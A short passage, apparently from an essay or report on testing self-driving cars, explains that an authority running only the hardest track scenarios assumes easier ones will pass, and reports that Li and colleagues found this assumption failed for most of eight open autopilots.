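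Physical tests of the car have a similar limit. An authority with time for only a few track tests might pick the hardest scenarios, assuming that a car that passes them will also pass easier ones. Li and colleagues tested this assumption on their eight open autopilots and found that it did not hold for most of them.
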